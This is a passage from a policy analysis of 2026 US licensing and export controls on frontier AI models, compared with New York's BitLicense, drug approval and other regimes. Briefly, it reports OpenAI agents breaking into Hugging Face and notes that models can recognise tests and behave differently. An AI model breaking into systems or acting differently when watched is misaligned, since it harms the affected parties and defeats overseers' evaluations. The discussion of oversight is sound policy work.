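No court has settled any of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June because some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said that losing Fable threatened its survival. It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after Commerce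 lifted the controls. Commerce could therefore send the same kind of letter again, and a company challenging it would have to start the legal argument from the beginning.

### The missing parts of a licensing scheme

The June letter created an export licence for two models. The review of GPT-5.6 and the August framework are closer to product approval, although no statute provides for such approval. Neither tests whether a company is fit to operate.

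| Part | The June directive | The August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clear: two named models | Partly secret: closed models above a classified threshold |
| Eligibility | Missing: no published test for getting a licence or joining the list of approved users | Secret or missing: nobody outside knows how officials choose trusted partners |
| Evaluation | Present but unpublished: the public has only Anthropic's summary | Present but secret: includes a classified test of hacking ability |
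| Deadline | Missing: the requirement applied "until further notice" | Partial: up to 30 days of access, with no known deadline for a decision |
| Appeal | Weak: an ordinary export appeal at best | None known |
| Named agency | Present: Commerce | Missing: several offices share the review |

Commerce's export rules generally let a company appeal to an under secretary, but an appeal is of little use when the Secretary has signed the order. Export law also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disliked the result of a voluntary review couldn't rely on the order in court.

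In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for most of what the approval process lacked: public standards, the names of the responsible officials, time limits, a way to appeal, and criteria for telling an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Despite its faults, the New York bill would at least let a rejected applicant know which agency had refused it and why, and give it a hearing.

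### Who decided

Commerce signed the letters, but other offices did much to shape the policy. Anthropic reported that it had also dealt with the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the national security agencies. The 2 June order gave the main work on the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and required Commerce only to be available for consultation.

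That part of the order doesn't mention the US State Department. The department's most visible role was answering foreign complaints afterwards. European lawmakers had said the June shutdown proved that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology their countries depended on. On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable with replies, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Diplomats were to say that a pause on narrow uses or a 30-day testing period was not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button". They were also to recommend American AI products as the best available.

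The talking points didn't match what had happened. A single letter had led Anthropic to turn off two models worldwide within hours, including for allies who used Mythos to defend their networks. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety concerns but thought Washington's use of tariffs and sanctions against its friends would make the message hard for them to accept. A day's warning might have let embassies explain the order before customers found the models were gone.

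A rule on chips in November showed even more clearly that the department that signs a decision may not have made it. Commerce announced the rule on 15 November. The department's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and military policy. A company that wanted to know why the rule was written as it was would therefore have to ask offices that don't normally issue export licences.

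The rule took effect on 19 November and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with remote computing equivalent to more than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule controls the shipment of the chips, so it doesn't depend on the doubtful idea that remote access is itself an export.

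The same rule formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, which the administration had already said it wouldn't enforce. To restrict another model, officials will need either a new rule or another letter to one company.

### Speed and favouritism

The case for acting fast is that a jailbreak can spread online within hours, while an ordinary rule can take months to write. An attacker who has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software also keeps that knowledge after the model goes offline. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July, made the danger harder to dismiss. A Commerce Department spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), defended the two weeks of talks in June as diligent work to protect security and American leadership in AI. Even Anthropic accepts that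 the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

These arguments support a quick suspension, but they are a weaker defence for keeping private a framework that officials spent two months writing. The tests may have to stay secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But officials could publish the definition of a covered model and the rules for an appeal without helping anyone cheat.

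Critics fear that secret standards let officials reward their allies. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's release to help a competitor in which the President's family has invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

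The administration's record with Anthropic adds to the suspicion. Before June, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute. In August a federal judge in California found the label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about the export controls.

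Evidence is mixed on whether officials singled out Anthropic in June. They didn't restrict the other companies' models that could write the same exploit, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. But they limited OpenAI's launch two weeks later, and Sacks says that Anthropic received a voluntary request before the letter. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the two cases. Lutnick said he lifted the controls because the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but that explanation is too vague to support a comparison.

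Secrecy also unintentionally helps large companies. A small developer that wasn't invited to the August briefing has to decide, without having read the terms, whether to submit a model, a problem Semafor raised on the day of the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

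### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

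- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they break into other systems, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On 4 October he also announced a task force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

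The task force met the companies on 3 December and announced dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before minimum standards exist.

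The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the published terms do not make a release depend on what an auditor finds. The accord also does not change the Commerce Department's power over exports, so a company could meet every deadline and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

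## What licensing has done in other industries

The federal approvals of 2026 are too recent and too secret to show whether official permission makes AI safer. But New York has licensed virtual currency businesses, another young digital industry, since 2015, and economists have studied licences for workers and approvals for medicines for much longer.

### New York's virtual-currency licence

In June 2015 DFS began requiring a licence, usually called a BitLicense, from companies that store, trade, transmit or issue virtual currencies such as Bitcoin for New Yorkers. It resembles the licence in the New York licensing bill, because DFS judges both the company and its products. In *Statement of Adrienne A. Harris* (2023), the superintendent at the time told Congress that DFS examines an applicant's capital, its cybersecurity and the character of the people who control it. DFS then writes a supervisory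 agreement for each company and must approve each new product. A licensee must always hold at least 110% of the capital DFS has set for it.

The application fee is $5,000, according to JD Supra. CoinGeek's *BitLicense oversight criticized in New York comptroller report* puts the legal fees in 2019 at around $100,000. Licensees also need a bond or trust account for their customers, typically of at least $500,000 (Rimon's *Regulating The Wild West of Cryptocurrencies*). The application and legal fees alone would be about 5% of annual revenue for a company of Larkfield's size and about 0.02% for a company with revenue of $500 million.

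#### Waiting and leaving

DFS was slow from the start. Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who created the licence, left just after the rules took effect, and some of the senior staff who understood it soon followed. Fortune (2016) reported that by October 2016 DFS had granted two licences and refused four, with 15 applications still pending. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed that DFS had received 36 applications by November 2018, of which it had approved ten and refused five.

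Genesis Global Trading, already a registered broker-dealer, waited nearly three years for the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) to grant it the fifth BitLicense. *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) compared this with Japan, which created a licence for virtual-currency exchanges in April 2017 and had issued 16 by the start of 2018. One New York applicant had to resubmit its paperwork because a financial quarter ended before DFS replied. Another said that each of DFS's demands was reasonable, but that the process shouldn't take three years.

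Existing companies that applied in time could keep operating while they waited. That spared their customers a sudden shutdown, but it also let Bittrex, an exchange, serve New Yorkers from its application in 2015 until DFS refused it a licence in April 2019. DFS found that Bittrex had not shown it would run its business honestly, fairly and carefully (Regulation Tomorrow's *New York denies Bittrex a virtual currency license* (2019)). Some Bittrex customers had opened accounts under names such as "Donald Duck". If an AI law let Larkfield's program stay in hospitals during its application, the agency would need a firm deadline. Otherwise, a bad program could also stay there for years.

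Other companies left New York, and WAMC's *New York State BitLicense Triggers Exodus of Startups* (2015) named eleven, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. Coinbase, Gemini and several other well-funded companies stayed (Fortune, 2015). Coin Center, which campaigns for the industry, worried more that the requirements might deter people with a new idea and no money from ever starting a company (*Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense's threat to innovation*), though nobody can count the companies that were never started for this reason.

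Both good and bad companies left. A year after Bitfinex's departure, hackers stole about $72 million in bitcoin from it, and it passed the loss on to its customers by cutting every account by 36%, so New Yorkers were better off without it. Kraken has had no comparable disaster, and its departure mostly meant that New Yorkers had one fewer exchange to choose from.

#### What the licence prevented

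In May 2025 Harris said that the failed companies FTX, Voyager and Celsius "didn't pass our test" and so couldn't do business in New York (CoinDesk (2025)). That is only partly right, because DFS hadn't rejected FTX's American arm. The Block's *NY regulator warns against Congress overriding state crypto regimes* reports that its application was still pending when the group collapsed in November 2022. The slow process that kept FTX out also delayed sound companies.

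DFS has a better claim to success with Terra, whose collapse in 2022 cost investors billions of dollars. Licensees could offer only the currencies that DFS allowed, and it had never approved Terra. Officials had examined this type of product and judged it unsafe, as supporters of AI licensing hope an agency would do with a dangerous model.

Some New Yorkers lost money despite the licensing requirement. The state's attorney general alleged in 2023 that more than 26,000 of them had invested with Celsius, which had no licence. Companies operating without a licence risked civil penalties, but no state senator proposed making it a specific crime until January 2026, with up to 15 years in prison for the largest businesses (Crowell & Moring's *Proposed NY Legislation May Mean Potential Criminal Charges For Unlicensed Crypto Firms* (2026)).

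Customers of approved companies also lost access to their assets. Gemini, which holds a DFS trust charter (an alternative to the licence), offered a lending programme with a sister company of Genesis Global Trading. Withdrawals stopped in November 2022, and customers did not get their assets back until 2024. At least 29,000 of them were New Yorkers, according to the attorney general. An AI licence could fail in the same way if it covered a developer but not the affiliate that runs its riskiest work.

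The licence has been more useful for punishing companies after approval. DFS reached settlements of $30 million with Robinhood's crypto business in 2022 (Proskauer's *New York financial regulator brings first AML and cybersecurity enforcement action*), $100 million with Coinbase in 2023, and $48.5 million with the licensed company Paxos in 2025, over a currency it issued for the exchange Binance (Aganga-Williams (2026), in *Financial Crime 2026*). Robinhood's faults dated from 2019 and 2020, soon after DFS licensed it, so the original examination had evidently not ensured that the company's controls would keep up with its business.

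#### The comptroller's audit

In January 2024 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DFS's work between July 2018 and July 2023. He found only "limited assurance" that DFS was supervising the licence adequately. Two of the eight applicants sampled had not completed the fingerprinting that DFS uses for background checks. One company got its licence four years after filing its assessment of money-laundering risks. DFS was supposed to examine each licensee's finances every two years but took three on average, CoinGeek reports.

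Eight is a small sample. DFS replied that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had dealt with them, but the comptroller's office found that several remained (CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024)). By then, Harris had added 50 professionals to the unit (Orrick's *NYDFS calls its virtual currency framework the “gold standard”* (2023)). Even so, an agency with long experience regulating banks took years to carry out its own procedures for a few dozen companies. Under the New York licensing bill, an agency with less expertise would have to do more.

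DFS has since tried to speed up licensing. It now grants conditional licences to newcomers that work with an existing licensee. Under an October 2026 agreement with Wyoming, it will try to decide within six months on applications from companies that Wyoming has supervised for at least three years (National Law Review's *NYDFS and Wyoming Agree to Coordinate Digital Asset Oversight*). It is still licensing new companies, including the trading firm B2C2 in November (The Block's *B2C2 wins BitLicense for New York OTC crypto trading* (2026)).

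#### Investment after the licence

The most careful economic study of the licence found that it helped New York's start-ups. Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar (2024), in *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures*, matched virtual-currency companies based in New York with similar ones in other states and followed both groups for two years before and after the rules of June 2015. The comparison suggests that the rules led the New York companies to raise about $1.1 million more on average, with start-ups gaining most. The economists argue that compulsory disclosure helped investors tell good projects from bad ones. They ran the same test on California, which had no such licence, and found no effect.

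This is good evidence against the claim that a strict licence must drive investors away. But the study sorts companies by where they are headquartered, so it doesn't capture what New Yorkers lost when Kraken, a Californian company, stopped serving them. It also doesn't measure the effect of holding a licence. DFS had granted only three by mid-2017, so most of the extra money must have gone to companies without a licence, such as software firms that didn't need one.

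Soares (2026) found a different pattern under the European Union's newer rules. The study compared European start-ups with companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore and estimated that the rules raised venture funding by 7% to 9%, with no significant change for early-stage companies. AI companies already attract enormous investment, though, so they need a licence far more to reassure hospitals and the public than to reassure investors.

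### Licences for workers

Economists have mostly studied licences for individual workers. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in a national survey that about 29% of American workers needed a licence in 2008, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed workers. Some of that gap may reflect ability, since people who pass licensing examinations might have earned more anyway.

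Later studies used differences between states to better isolate the effects of licensing. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing an occupation reduces the number of people working in it by 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated that it raises wages by 15% and cuts employment by 29%. They also found that consumers valued the improvement in quality at only about 80% of the increase in prices.

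These estimates come only from occupations that some states license and others don't, which are probably the ones where the danger is least obvious. Every state licenses surgeons, so they can't show what would happen if a state stopped licensing them.

Studies have found mixed effects of licensing on quality. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that in an online marketplace for home repairs, stricter licensing went with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no happier. Customers paid more attention to prices and reviews than to whether a tradesman had a licence. But D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied states that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that the requirement cut maternal deaths by about 7%. The results may differ because a homeowner can see a badly painted wall, while a pregnant woman in 1920 could hardly judge whether a midwife knew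 how to prevent infection. Health officials knew how, and could test midwives on it.

A hospital buying Larkfield's scan reader is more like the pregnant woman, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years. Officials can test the program on scans with known diagnoses, so they can also set a definite requirement. The comparison with midwives is weaker for a frontier model, because buyers know little about its dangers and officials don't know much more.

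The wage figures don't apply to AI companies. They measure what happens when a person has to spend months in training, whereas a company pays lawyers and testers and spreads the cost over its customers. The effect on entry probably does apply, most of all to small companies. V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found this effect among American childcare centres, which are also businesses. Requiring one fewer child per member of staff reduced the number of centres by about 10% without improving their quality. Requiring an extra year of education for directors reduced the number by 3% to 4% but improved quality. An AI agency should therefore judge each condition of a licence separately.

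### What drug approval delayed and what it revealed

The US system for medicines grew in two steps. In 1938, after liquid sulfanilamide had poisoned patients, Congress made companies submit evidence that their drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required companies to show through trials that a drug worked.

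In 1973, Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 law. The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and he calculated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had other causes. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that the number of new drugs produced for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no such rule on effectiveness at the time. If they are right, the law explains only part of the American decline.

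Many drugs that companies had sold under the old rules also didn't work. The FDA had outside experts review the medicines it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades. Neither the companies nor the market had produced the evidence to expose them until the law required it.

An experiment on heart patients shows why that evidence matters. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected them to prevent deaths after a heart attack, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A government-funded trial then gave one of the drugs or a placebo to 1,455 such patients. Within about ten months, 7.7% of those on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo. The drugs suppressed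 irregular heartbeats, as earlier tests had shown, but they increased deaths. Officials could make a similar mistake if they judged a chatbot safe because it refused every dangerous question on a test.

Delays in approving drugs do harm patients. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to have helped patients a good deal.

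The target dates may have been less helpful than the staff. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to have serious safety problems later as drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, officials rush as a deadline approaches. The New York licensing bill goes further than a target date by automatically approving a modification when the agency misses the deadline. Letting the company take a late agency to court, or refunding the company's fee, would be safer.

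#### Which conditions AI meets

*Certified Safe* cites aviation as well as medicine, noting that US commercial flights had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That record owes much to pilots and air traffic control as well as to aircraft approval. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before approving it, and two later crashes of the aircraft, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

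Approval works best when a few conditions hold, and AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | Medicines | Larkfield's scan reader | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the tests | Yes: controlled trials | Mostly: scans with confirmed diagnoses | Partly: good tests of hacking, but few agreed pass marks |
| Officials can measure the harm | Yes: deaths and side effects | Yes: missed tumours and false alarms | Partly: common errors, but not rare disasters |
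| The product stays the same | Yes | Partly: retraining changes it | No: developers revise models constantly |
| The product behaves the same when tested | Yes | Probably | Not reliably: models can recognise tests |
| The seller can withdraw it | Mostly | Yes | Only if nobody outside has the weights |

*Certified Safe* lists reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems, but the FDA's history is somewhat encouraging. The modern drug trial developed largely after the law began to require proof. Before then, companies had little reason to pay for good tests. A licensing law might similarly push AI companies to invent better tests.

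Tests are easier to repeat in AI than in medicine. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million conversations, testers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. No drug company could recruit three million patients for a trial, but a developer can run that many automated conversations. It is harder to make those conversations resemble what real users will do, especially users trying to get past the safeguards.

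### Regulatory capture

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a small number of companies can organise to get rules that keep competitors out, while the cost is spread over millions of customers who hardly notice it. Aquilina and colleagues found some support for this in virtual currency. States where the industry had lobbied passed more rules, and the effect of lobbying was four times as large in states with big financial sectors. Consumer complaints also led to more rules.

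The theory gives a reason to be suspicious when large AI companies favour licensing. If a licence cost every frontier developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.1% of that revenue, and would gain if the cost discouraged even one serious competitor. A laboratory with a budget of $50 million would lose a fifth of it. Altman's support for a licence in 2023 fits the theory, though a sincere fear of the technology would explain it just as well.

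The other danger is that officials go easy on companies that might employ them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners and found that they granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Lawsky joined the board of Ripple, a virtual-currency company, in 2017. DFS had licensed Ripple in 2016, after he left, so his move isn't evidence of favouritism. But a rule that makes officials wait a year or two before joining a company they regulated would not have prevented it, because he had already waited that long.

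Exempting small companies answers much of Stigler's objection. If only companies with revenue or AI spending in the hundreds of millions need a company licence, a large developer that asks for licensing is mostly asking for rules for itself and companies of similar size. But an exemption also gives companies a reason to stay below the threshold. French companies face many extra duties once they have 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many companies with 49. An AI company might likewise delay its growth, or split its business if the threshold didn't count affiliates.

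Outside scrutiny helps reduce leniency. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The study found no sign that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Worries about the local economy and a shortage of resources fit the evidence better. DFS might therefore be lenient with an AI company that employs many New Yorkers, even if every official is honest.

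The comptroller's audit of DFS shows that a state can check its own regulator, but it came more than eight years after the licence began. In 2018 DFS wouldn't tell Wieczner how many applications were pending. An AI agency should have to publish its applications, decisions and waiting times every quarter, so that journalists and rejected companies can see whether it treats large and small applicants alike.

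### Registration, liability and private certifiers

The main substitutes for a licence each avoid some of its drawbacks. The table compares them as they would apply to a company like Larkfield or a frontier developer.

| | Power to stop a system before use | Who produces safety evidence | Cost to small companies | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Strong | The company, for officials to check | High unless the law exempts them | High: officials control entry |
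| Registration with public reports | None | The company, for anyone to read | Low | Low: officials decide little |
| Liability | Weak: a court must order it | Both sides, after an injury | Low until someone sues | Low: many judges and juries |
| Private certification with protection from lawsuits | Weak: companies can decline | The company, for a certifier to check | Moderate, but voluntary | High if companies choose and pay the certifier |

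Registration can change what companies do if it makes them publish their results. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal law made the larger ones mail an annual report on water quality to every customer. The larger suppliers cut their violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%. Customers knew what counted as a violation because the law had defined safe levels for each contaminant. Published AI safety reports have no such levels yet, so a worried customer has less basis for a complaint.

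The effects of liability depend on who is best placed to take precautions. In 1994 Congress protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents involving those planes then fell by about 14%, apparently because owners flew more cautiously once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A hospital could likewise check Larkfield's program more carefully, but a bank attacked by a hacker using an AI model could not take that precaution because it never chose the model.

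The most developed plan for private certifiers is Ball's (2025) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injuries) when a customer misuses its model. Other claims, such as those under civil rights and consumer protection law, could still go ahead. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which methods of oversight work.

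The plan could start sooner than a licence, and it suits a field where nobody yet knows the best tests. Like the company licence discussed earlier, it would apply to the whole company. But it relies on developers being afraid of lawsuits. If a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for misuse, certification at $10 million is well worth buying. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, the protection is worth little and the most careless companies will stay out. The protection would also leave the bank able to sue only the hacker, who is probably abroad or penniless. A legislature could require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, which would help victims while keeping most of the incentive to get certified.

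Competition between certifiers is the greater risk, because companies may choose the most lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers chose half of 473 factories at random, assigned their auditors by lot, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

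Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and government could add the Gujarat rules to them. Developers could then no longer choose whom to hire, which would remove some of the competition Ball wants. Officials could still compare the certifiers' results and drop the worst performers. The state would also need its own testers to repeat a sample of the certifiers' work.
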